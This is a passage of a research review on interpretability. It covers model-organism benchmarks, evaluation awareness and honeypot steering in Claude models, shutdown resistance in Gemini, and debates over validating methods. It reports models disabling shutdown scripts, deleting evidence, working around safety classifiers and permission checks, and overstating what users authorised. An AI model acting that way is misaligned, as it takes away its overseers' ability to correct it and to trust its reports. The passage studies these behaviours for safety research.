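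The most important difference between the studies is whether behaviour stayed constant. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, it changed. The traces in one small Llama model fell to the baseline, but the model also believed the false facts less, so there was less belief to detect. Weaker belief can't be the whole explanation, because their other two models lost much less of the belief and still had weaker traces.

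Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to restore the behaviour to the same rate, which may also have restored some of the traces. For the cake quirk, the mixed preference recipe used about 6,750 pairs that carried the quirk, compared with about 2,700 in the plain recipe. The studies also differ in that Minder and colleagues diluted only documents about false facts, while Szablewski and colleagues also used conversations and preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues drew their unrelated conversations and preference pairs from a collection that was about 36% duplicates, so the added material was less varied than they had intended.

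Both results can therefore be right. Adding unrelated text to a fixed set of documents often weakens the traces, but a mixed model is not reliably harder to read than an unmixed one that behaves the same way. Benchmark designers need to compare models that behave the same way, so they shouldn't assume that mixing has made their test harder.

Mixing chat data into the training can also introduce new artefacts. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, age and gender in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and compared versions trained with and without added chat data. The versions without it left almost no readable traces, so there was no problem for the chat data to fix. In all six comparisons, adding it made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat collection, 11.1% of the reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, compared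 with 1.5% for the original model.

### Why narrow training is different

Before either study appeared, Cloud and Slocum (2025) gave reasons in *Narrow finetuning is different* to be careful with models fine-tuned on a single kind of data. They pointed out three differences from ordinary training.

- *Salience*: the model may represent the subject of its training too strongly, even when the subject is irrelevant.
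- *Underspecification*: narrow data does not constrain most of the model's behaviour, so unrelated behaviour can change in odd ways, as in emergent misalignment.
- *Fragility*: what the model learned may not carry over well to new contexts. Cloud and Slocum only suspect this.

Salience is the difference most directly relevant to interpretability. Slocum planted false facts in models to test auditing methods and noticed that the models sometimes mentioned them in barely related conversations. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found signs of the facts before anyone had asked a relevant question, which made the auditing problem too easy. New models trained on a mixture of documents and general text still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

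A researcher who had worked on models with password-protected abilities said that, in a toy experiment, fine-tuned versions had been more fragile than versions trained from scratch. He guessed that unlocking an ability takes two to ten times as many examples as his team had estimated.

Salience could explain why integrated quirks are often hard to find, since over 97% of the data in the integrated recipe is unrelated to the quirk. Half the examples in the mixed recipes still concern the quirk, which may be too many to reduce its salience. But salience doesn't readily explain why the logit lens scored highest on the integrated Italian food model, or why the source of the data mattered so much.

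The integrated recipe also uses a lower learning rate, far more training and an earlier starting point, so the experiment can't show which of these makes the quirk harder to read. A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune a finished model at the same low learning rate on preference data in which only about 2% of the pairs carry the quirk. If the quirk were then as hard to read as in the integrated model, its share of the data would probably matter more than the stage of training.

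### How far the results reach

Both base models have only about a billion parameters, which Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge is probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception. A habit of mentioning submarines is also tied to an obvious topic and vocabulary, while a model may deceive people on any subject.

Integrated training changed only the preference stage. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find, but did not test this. They checked the effect of data order only on the cake quirk, for which most tools scored so low that the results had little room to vary.

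A test model can be realistic in how it acquired a behaviour but unrealistic in how well it otherwise works, and models that work better are sometimes easier to read and sometimes harder. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models from the study and found that the logit lens tended to reveal more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). In their own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. Among models with the race bias, a related tool, the Jacobian lens, revealed more about the bias in those that answered medical questions more accurately. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality.

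### Working rules for a benchmark

These results suggest several rules for anyone building a benchmark from planted behaviours:

- Plant each behaviour with several recipes and in more than one base model, and report the results separately. An average could hide a tool that works on only one recipe.
- Match how often the models show the behaviour, and publish the rates. Check prompts where the behaviour should not appear, and find out whether someone could guess it from ordinary answers.
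- Include an integrated version where the original training data is public, and a distilled version where it is not.
- Measure false positives by scoring each tool's output for behaviours that nobody planted in that model. When Szablewski and colleagues did this for SAEs on Gemma, only one of 12 models scored above the noise level on general prompts.
- Report results with and without access to an earlier version of the model. An auditor may not have one.
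- Check that the test model still works normally. This includes its general knowledge, conversation and reasoning, and whether it repeats its training data.

A test model can reveal its trained behaviour simply by repeating its training data. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines 18,584 texts generated by AuditBench's smaller Qwen models that were trained on documents. About 15% of the texts mentioned the fictional assistant or laboratory from those documents. In a sample of 300 texts with such mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results came from the Llama models. Even so, any benchmark that trains models on documents should check for such leaks.

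Damage to a test model is sometimes partly reversible. Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over ordinary fine-tuning, followed by averaging the result with the original model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Here $W$ is the new model's weights and $q$ is the share taken from the trained model. In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed about the same as $q$ fell from 1 to 0.8. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as $q$ decreased. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to be a useful test. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could optimise for such measures without making the model more realistic.

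### What easy test models are still good for

An easy test model can still help rule a tool out. If a tool can't find a behaviour that has left conspicuous traces, there is little reason to trust it on a behaviour that hasn't. Arcadia Alignment makes a related distinction between severe test models, which suit tests of safety measures, and natural ones, which are better for studying how a property arises. A severe case is a demanding test of a method meant to suppress a behaviour, but usually an easy test of a method meant to detect it, so a detection method's failure is more informative than its success. Cloud and Slocum add that a future scheming model's goals might be prominent even in unrelated situations, in which case a conspicuous test model would be fairly realistic.

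A model that is easy for one tool may be hard for another. The plain conversation recipe would make the logit lens look useless on the Italian food quirk, but the same recipe gave the logit lens its best result on the submarine quirk. Researchers should reject a tool only after it fails on several recipes, preferably including one known to leave readable evidence in the activations.

The logit lens fails in this way when used without an earlier checkpoint. On the submarine model, it scored 68.7% with the checkpoint and about 0.001% at the same layer without it. Without a checkpoint, it stayed at or below 0.1% on every OLMo model in the main comparison, which is good evidence that the logit lens alone would not find quirks like these in models of this size.

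## Linking a task to its safety use: tests on deployed models

A result on a test model matters for safety only if it carries over to the models people worry about. Whether it does is uncertain for planted behaviours, because how a model learned a behaviour affects which tools can find it. Some researchers therefore prefer to study deployed models. With either kind of model, researchers still have to argue that a result on the task applies to the safety use, and that argument is easier to check when each step is written out.

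### The chain and its assumptions

Google DeepMind's team derives its safety uses from broader aims. For the aim of catching an AI system that is scheming against people, it gives two example safety uses, each with a matching proxy task. The table lists the assumptions that each step seems to rely on.

| | Finding hidden goals | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety use | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Detect deception in future systems |
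| Assumption behind it | A scheming system has a goal that people could find before it acts | A scheming system lies at some point when people are checking |
| Proxy task | Plant a known goal in a model and see whether people or AI agents can find it | Detect natural cases of lying, such as a model denying that it faked test results |
| Assumption behind it | Planted goals resemble goals that arise by themselves | The false statements are really lies, and future lies will look similar inside the model |

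If the two assumptions in a chain are independent and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is only about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The hidden-goals chain is weakest at the last step. DeepMind's team points out that some of the winning solutions in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game amounted to an elaborate text search for suspicious training documents. The team is very unsure whether these solutions would work on a real hidden goal. A goal that arose by itself would have no documents describing it. It might also be hard to put into words, unlike a planted goal, which starts as a written sentence.

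An earlier step in the lie-detection chain could fail, because a scheming system might do harm by leaving things out without saying anything false. The last step is also doubtful, because it is hard to label naturally occurring false statements confidently as lies. Future models may also reason in vectors instead of words. DeepMind's team considers deception in such models an extremely important problem but doesn't yet know enough about what they will look like to study it productively.

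Researchers can sometimes strengthen a chain by restricting the task. For example, people may be unable to judge the output of a system much more capable than they are. To imitate this, the team suggests that researchers could agree not to read a present-day model's output and to show it only to a weaker model.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of a good proxy task is Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its safety use is to stop future models from acting differently in tests. For Anthropic, the work was a real task rather than a proxy, because the company was about to release the model and needed to know whether it could trust its own safety tests.

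Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 *honeypots*, invented situations in which a model seems to have an opportunity to misbehave. In one, a compliance check is about to expose the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

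The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE directions, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token. Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and steering away from some made it misbehave. With one vector, the model deleted the incriminating files.

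They repeated the experiment with two other sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The often-quoted figure of 8% is therefore the highest result from 14 vectors on one of three sets of prompts. Most of the vectors produced rates of 1–5% or zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 had genuinely improved, and that recognising tests probably explained only part of its good behaviour.

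The task is highly relevant to safety because the result bore directly on how far Anthropic could rely on its tests. It is also realistic in the ways that matter most, since it used a frontier model and nobody had planted the behaviour. The honeypots are less realistic. DeepMind's team considers current alignment tests highly contrived and wonders whether the model was reacting to fiction in general rather than to tests.

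### Why nobody knows the true rate

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved if it had mistaken the honeypots for real situations. Reporting the vector with the largest effect raises the estimate, while any awareness that remains after steering lowers it. With only 100 prompts, chance also affects the estimate. If the prompts are treated as a random sample of such situations, the 95% confidence interval for the misbehavior rate is 0–3.6% with zero cases of misbehavior and about 3.5–15% with eight.

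A more basic problem is that a vector may change more than the model's awareness of the test. Suppose that a vector $v$ is the average of a direction $a$ for test awareness and a direction $e$ for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it from an activation $x$ with strength $c$ gives

$$x-cv=x-\frac{c}{2}a-\frac{c}{2}e$$

The model then becomes both less aware of the test and less ethical, so its misbehaviour is weak evidence of how it would act outside a test. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompts used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour. DeepMind's team doesn't believe it happened here either, but considers it important to check.

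Anthropic's main control tests a simpler explanation, that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. Steering with ten random SAE directions caused no misaligned actions. These random directions had the same length as the other SAE vectors, but the vectors from prompt pairs varied in length. According to DeepMind's team, the best vector came from a prompt pair, so the control doesn't match it exactly.

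The financial crimes prompts provide a little more evidence that the vector doesn't directly remove ethical behaviour. If it did, it should have caused misconduct there too, and it caused none, although those prompts may be worse at provoking misconduct. A stricter control would apply the same method to a model that doesn't recognise the honeypots as tests. If steering also made that model misbehave more, the vector would be doing something besides removing awareness.

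### Model organisms as a partial answer key

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Tim Hua and colleagues built a model organism for which the right answer is known. The model adds type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints.

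This helps with the problem of mixed vectors. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a vector that only made the model less ethical shouldn't remove them. The experiment is good evidence that steering can make a model act as it would in deployment, but it cannot show whether 8% was the right figure for Sonnet 4.5.

The newer organism, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign provides a label for each prompt. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

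| Prompts | No intervention | Told that this is not an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| BBH reasoning problems | 63.2% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| Real user conversations | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A sentence in the prompt worked better than the steering vector. DeepMind's team could not think of a method it expected to outperform steering on Sonnet 4.5, but a sentence like this is an obvious baseline. It might fail on a model that recognises tests well and has no reason to believe the sentence. The wording also matters, since telling the organism that it was in deployment left the rate on MMLU at 98.3%, perhaps because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time.

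The researchers found it harder to detect the organism's awareness than to change it. When they tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, the median AUC across four sets of prompts was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.63 for the best activation oracle reading, and 0.72 for the best Jacobian lens reading. The vector that worked best for steering scored 0.49 as a probe, which is no better than guessing. A vector can therefore be useful for changing a model's behaviour without helping to detect what the model has recognised.

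The organism has a serious gap, however, because it reacts mainly to the format of exam questions. In the prompts most like Anthropic's honeypots, the model plays an agent with an opportunity to harm its employer. The sign appeared in 0.2% of answers to these prompts, and in only 0.4% when they included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation. The organism therefore provides almost no answer key for the kind of test that misled Anthropic.

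Removing test awareness may not make a model look worse. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open-weight models towards or away from test awareness, and the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in both direction and size. A model may be more willing to answer a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that another simple baseline, removing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated test awareness even in capable models.

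### When reading the reasoning is enough

DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro also began with worrying behaviour that nobody had planted, but the team did not need white-box tools. Gemini had learned that if it requested the next maths problem, it would be shut down before finishing them all. Models sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown.

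The safety use is to find out whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. Nanda gives the more serious example of a model that puts a major security flaw into important monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether the model did this deliberately or because it was confused, since the right response would be very different in each case.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. If so, a prompt giving priority to the shutdown should have ended the resistance, and it did. This is good evidence about Gemini in this situation, but it doesn't apply to every model. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team suspects that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve,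 but it cannot investigate closed models.

Reading the reasoning was less useful for Sonnet 4.5, because it showed that the model recognised the tests but not what it would have done if it hadn't. The obvious black-box solution is to write more realistic tests. This is difficult, partly because models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests.

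Written reasoning could also become less trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### What interpretability contributed to audits in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows why auditors want evidence besides what a model writes. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that awareness of being evaluated had fallen.

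Auditors have since used model internals to check whether a model is aware of being tested when it doesn't say so. In its June 2026 audit of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Anthropic used interpretability to study reckless actions that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took in pursuit of a user's goals. The analysis indicated that the model was aware these actions crossed a line as it took them. This matters because a careless mistake and a knowing violation can look the same from outside but call for different remedies.

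These audits show that interpretability tools can help answer questions developers actually have. They are weaker evidence that the answers are right, because nobody has an independent record of what the models recognised. An internal signal for "transgressive" might respond to the kind of action described, even if the model had not judged its own conduct. The poor results on the Qwen organism are a reason for caution, although Anthropic's tools and models differ from the ones tested there.

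In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists white-box analysis under the reliability of its alignment assessment. This role is more limited than certifying a model as safe, and closer to what the Sonnet 4.5 work achieved.

### Knowledge that real models withhold

DeepMind's team suggests another way to test methods on real models. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the models contain information that they don't give users. Researchers could test a method for extracting secrets by checking whether it recovers some of this information.

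This avoids one weakness of planted secrets, because the model learned the information in ordinary training and has no conspicuous traces from narrow fine-tuning. Experts can also check the answers. A developer may be able to check them even better against a *helpful-only* version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards and can give answers that the original would refuse to give.

The main weakness is that refusing is different from hiding. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison doesn't usually pretend not to know, whereas a scheming model might deny having a goal. Ordinary jailbreaks are also a strong baseline. We would learn little about interpretability from a white-box method's success unless the method recovered knowledge that jailbreaks miss, or recovered the same knowledge more reliably.

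### Toy problems or real models?

In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks accepts toy problems as a way to validate most insights. He grants that whether such problems will occur naturally is ultimately an empirical question, but thinks arguments about future AI systems can partly substitute for the evidence.

DeepMind's team holds artificial settings to a higher standard. It likes model organisms built to show one specific property, and is less enthusiastic about all-purpose imitations of a misaligned future model.

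Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. DeepMind's team wants to know which methods will be useful on future models as well as which insights are true. The team says most findings about current models aren't directly useful for safety, but matter because they show which methods work. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the 8% figure probably won't apply to a later model, but the steering technique might.

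The history of evaluation awareness partly supports both sides. Researchers predicted it for years, and according to DeepMind's team, nobody observed more than minor signs of it before 2025. A toy version built in 2023 because of those predictions would have addressed a real problem. Predicting which method would work was harder. The team says it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one, but on Sonnet 4.5 they did not beat a simple steering vector. Conceptual arguments therefore seem more useful for predicting problems than for choosing tools to solve them, and tests on real models are most valuable for choosing tools.

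### Evidence that methods carry over

The best evidence of transfer comes from steering. Vectors derived from contrasting prompts changed behaviour in the type-hint model, where the right answer was known, and in Sonnet 4.5, where it was not. A vector from Hua and colleagues' work also had some effect on the Qwen organism. The same general technique has therefore worked on both planted and natural evaluation awareness, though the strength of its effect varied greatly between sets of prompts.

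Evidence from other uses is less encouraging. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often become less effective on tasks related to, but distinct from, the ones used to make them. They add that these failures can go unnoticed because a vector that has stopped working produces no error message. They also cite a finding that activation oracles gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating models.

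A stronger test would compare several methods on a proxy task and again in real audits, to see whether the same ones did best. An answer key for the audits is hard to find, but behaviour discovered after release could provide part of one. For example, while monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. Researchers could give auditors the model without these records and see which tools led them to this behaviour.

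Such a test would have to handle rare behaviour. These cases, together with some in which the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a set of 100 ordinary prompts would have less than a 1% chance of producing an example. Auditors would have to search for situations that make the behaviour more likely, and the comparison should include black-box tools that also search for them.

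## Whether success on a task shows understanding of the model

A method can do well on a proxy task without anyone learning how the model works. If a feature correlates with the right answers, a method that uses it will score as well as one based on a correct account of the model. Success requires knowledge of the model's workings only if the task includes cases where the feature doesn't predict the right answer. Researchers also mean at least three different things by "understanding", and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

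### Prediction, control and explanation

Someone can *predict* a model's behaviour if they can say what it will do on new inputs. They can *control* it if they can change it as they intend. They can *explain* it if they can correctly describe the steps inside the network that produce it.

A hypothetical chat model refuses dangerous requests. Component A estimates how dangerous a request is and triggers a refusal if the estimate is high. Component B does the same, but only if A stops working. Most dangerous requests that people send happen to contain spelling mistakes.

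| Achievement | How someone manages it | Why the other two do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | They count spelling mistakes and predict a refusal when there are many | Correcting the spelling does not stop the refusals, and the count reveals nothing about A or B |
| Control | They add a large vector to the activations, which makes the model refuse everything | They still do not know which requests the unmodified model refuses, or why |
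| Explanation | They correctly describe what A does | Removing A changes nothing because B takes over, and the description does not give A's estimate for a new request |

The explanation fails to allow prediction or control only because it is incomplete. A full description of A and B would allow both, but nobody has a full description of a large model. Google DeepMind's team lists this kind of backup behaviour, called *self-repair*, among the obstacles to reverse-engineering networks.

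In real models, too, a method can succeed in one of these ways but not in others. In the Qwen model that marks its answers with a section sign during evaluations, the vector that worked best for steering was no better than guessing as a detector. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise gave some control over the model but explained very little.

### What a task needs to contain

If two accounts of a model predict the same behaviour on all the available inputs, success on those inputs can't favour either account. To distinguish them, a task has to include a case where their predictions differ.

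For example, Anthropic's model with 52 false beliefs about reward models has habits such as putting chocolate in recipes and writing Python variable names in camelCase, which Python programmers normally avoid. The model had learned that reward models favour all of these habits, and interpretability techniques can detect that this belief is active when the model shows a habit and that it affects the output. Marks points out that the habits could instead have been unrelated.

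An auditor who knows only a list of the model's habits would make the same predictions about ordinary recipes as one who also knows what connects the habits. But if someone suppressed the model's representation of what reward models prefer, only the auditor who knows the connection would expect the chocolate and the camelCase to disappear together. A task that required this prediction would test knowledge of the connection as well as the habits. Marks acknowledges that his team did not show interpretability to be the best way to win the original game, and that some behavioural techniques also worked well.

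Google DeepMind's team recommends testing understanding with predictions that don't use concepts from interpretability. A researcher might identify the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, write inputs that should fool the model if a hypothesis is right, or predict what an intervention will do.

A correct prediction is strong evidence of understanding only if luck or simple trial and error would probably have failed. Suppose a prompt has 20 sentences and deleting one of them would stop the behaviour. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of naming that sentence, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so for three unrelated prompts. But anyone who can run the model could find it in at most 20 attempts by deleting each sentence in turn. The task should therefore require people to name the sentence before they run anything.

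How the researcher arrived at the prediction also matters. In the work on hallucinations, steering with certain SAE entries changed whether a model answered or said it didn't know. DeepMind's team notes that many methods can find a vector that interferes with such answers, but they found this result interesting because the search that produced the entries made no reference to refusing to answer.

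Even a good prediction may show that researchers understand a model's reasons without showing that they understand its internals. The researchers who ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown worked out why it resisted, but they used only its written reasoning, so they learned nothing about its activations.

### Controls with nothing to understand

Another way to test a score is to remove what the method is supposed to explain and see whether the score falls. Researchers tested saliency maps this way by randomising the classifier, and have since run similar checks on SAEs.

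Heap and colleagues compared SAEs from trained and random-weight Pythia models. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored each description by marking words in a text and asking the language model to judge from the description whether the markings were right. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest ones.

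The score fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced every word's embedding with fresh noise each time the word appeared, so it does measure something. A description can be accurate only if the network responds consistently to the same word, and a random network does this too. In one untrained network, for example, an SAE entry was active on the word "trainers". Such an entry is easy to describe, but the description doesn't show what training does to a network.

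Trained networks also had some entries that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions. A score that counted only these would be a better test of whether an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of this kind, and they cite a chess experiment in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

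Korznikov and colleagues also gave their partly random SAEs two tests that look more like tasks. One measures how well a single SAE entry can classify texts by concept. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on it, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

The other test measures control. Given "Paris", a model will output "France" as the country. Researchers replace some of the SAE entries for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", and the edit succeeds if the model's output for the country changes to "Japan" while its output for the language stays "French". On this test the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

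These figures don't show the large difference between the restrictions. The table gives the explained variance for one SAE design and the editing scores for another.

| What the researchers restricted | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Each entry's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Each entry's direction stayed fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
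| The weights that decide when each entry is active stayed fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

"Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. That leaves a lot of room to learn. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1, training could produce

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f$$

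This direction satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 to the real feature. In Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$. An SAE could therefore learn a lot about the model while its directions still counted as near random under the restriction.

The SAEs with completely fixed directions are the cleaner control, and they did clearly worse at editing, so learned directions seem to help. Even so, random directions scored about 0.6, which is high for a test that seems to require finding the model's own concepts. This is probably because the test trains a selector to choose which entries to swap. With 73,728 directions to choose from, the selector can make a useful edit even from random ones. On the classification test, fixed random directions matched the ordinary SAE in one setting,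 at 0.70 each. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Methods that describe activations in plain language need a different control, because their descriptions may contain only what anyone could infer from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model the original text without the other model's activations and asked it the same questions. On some benchmarks, access to the activations did not improve the answers, so success on those benchmarks cannot show that a method has revealed anything about the model's internals. Pando's comparison of what a model represents with what it uses showed a similar weakness in the logit lens.

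### The case for tasks

The main argument for tasks is still that an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. The controls show that such an insight can succeed even so if the task includes a trained selector or leaks the answer in the input, but they also show how to fix these tasks.

A method can produce a useful result even if it explains the network poorly. Marks reports the researcher Martin Wattenberg's remark that some people had used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had the labels written in them. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the images. It would be a real discovery about the data, and a reason to expect the classifier to rely on the written labels, even if the maps did not show how the classifier reached its decisions.

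Google DeepMind's team distinguishes research that contributes a method from research that contributes understanding. A new method has to beat the baselines on a task, usually one relevant to safety. To support a new understanding of something important, researchers need only make and test non-trivial predictions, and comparison with other methods matters less. The team would also judge attempts at near-complete reverse-engineering "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

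### Full understanding as the goal

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older ambition to "fully understand how neural networks work". He gives two reasons for preferring this to quicker results.

Behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, for instance about whether a model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Future systems will also probably be very different from today's, and someone who makes a fix work by trial and error, without knowing why it works, cannot tell when it will stop working.

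Gao also disputes that researchers need outside tasks to measure progress. One of his measures tests whether a model still performs well when its activations are replaced with ones simulated from written explanations. The best available measures are so strict that all existing techniques get "a score of precisely zero", so researchers currently use weaker ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with the published circuit for the Mary and John task, which he describes as having more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. His measures are also internal to the field, and no black-box method can compete on them. Faithfulness scores, another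 internal measure, are sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits. Gao expects researchers to find such flaws and improve the measures.

A reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time would not help, the reader argued, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. The reader asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for reasonable but incomplete arguments.

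This seems right about completeness, but it doesn't refute much of Gao's case, since a debugger is useful even to people who understand only part of a program. Another reader added that developers who optimise against a simple internal signal give a model an incentive to hide what the signal detects. That reader suggested that deeper understanding may be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this.

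Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also defends deep theory, and compares doing without it to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. But he concedes that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when that testing starts to fail. He wrote this before Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to what he was looking for.

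### Does the score displace the understanding?

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes two ways to judge research, by whether it improves understanding of a model and by whether it improves a chosen metric. Researchers could in principle use both, but he argues that in practice the metric displaces understanding. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals and then have to beat black-box methods that don't require it. Projects survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

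Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate a model's activations into text. Anthropic warned that researchers cannot tell which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method fails as an account of the mechanism and might also fail as a safety monitor. The conclusion about mechanism follows from Anthropic's description. Finding out whether the method fails as a monitor requires testing it on a task with known ground truth.

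*Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* supports the shift to tasks but raises the same concern as the DeepMind team about optimising too hard for any one task.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world. Bau (2025) makes a similar argument in *In Defense of Curiosity*, using the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky. A reader replied that Galileo was not looking idly, because he hoped to settle a dispute about the planets. Bau agreed and added this context.

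The story also supports the use of tasks. Before Galileo looked at Jupiter, he had shown Venice's senators distant ships hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators could check what they had seen once the ships arrived, which gave people a reason to trust the telescope when he later reported moons that nobody could check in that way.

DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It gives particular weight to work that could be useful within two to five years, in case powerful AI arrives that soon.

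### Lindsey's approach

A project that Christina Lu led under Jack Lindsey illustrates his practice of saving tasks for a final check. The researchers began by asking "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. They spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal, and eventually noticed that the main direction along which the activations varied seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them their first concrete question to test, which was whether keeping the activations high along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. According to Google DeepMind's account, the project might have gone nowhere if they had started by looking for a task.

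Saving the task for the end also reduces the chance of reporting a method that passed by luck. Suppose a method that gives no insight has a 5% chance of passing a task by luck. If a team tries 20 such methods on the task and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the team chooses one method on other grounds and runs the task once, the chance remains 5%.

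The approach may not work as well for others. DeepMind's team attributes its success partly to excellent judgement about what to pursue and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot left to discover. It recommends that most researchers limit exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm the finding. If they find no such task, it recommends extending the limit at most once. Lindsey and DeepMind's team agree that a finding needs an objective test, and differ mainly on how soon to look for one.

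### Tasks that require knowledge of internals

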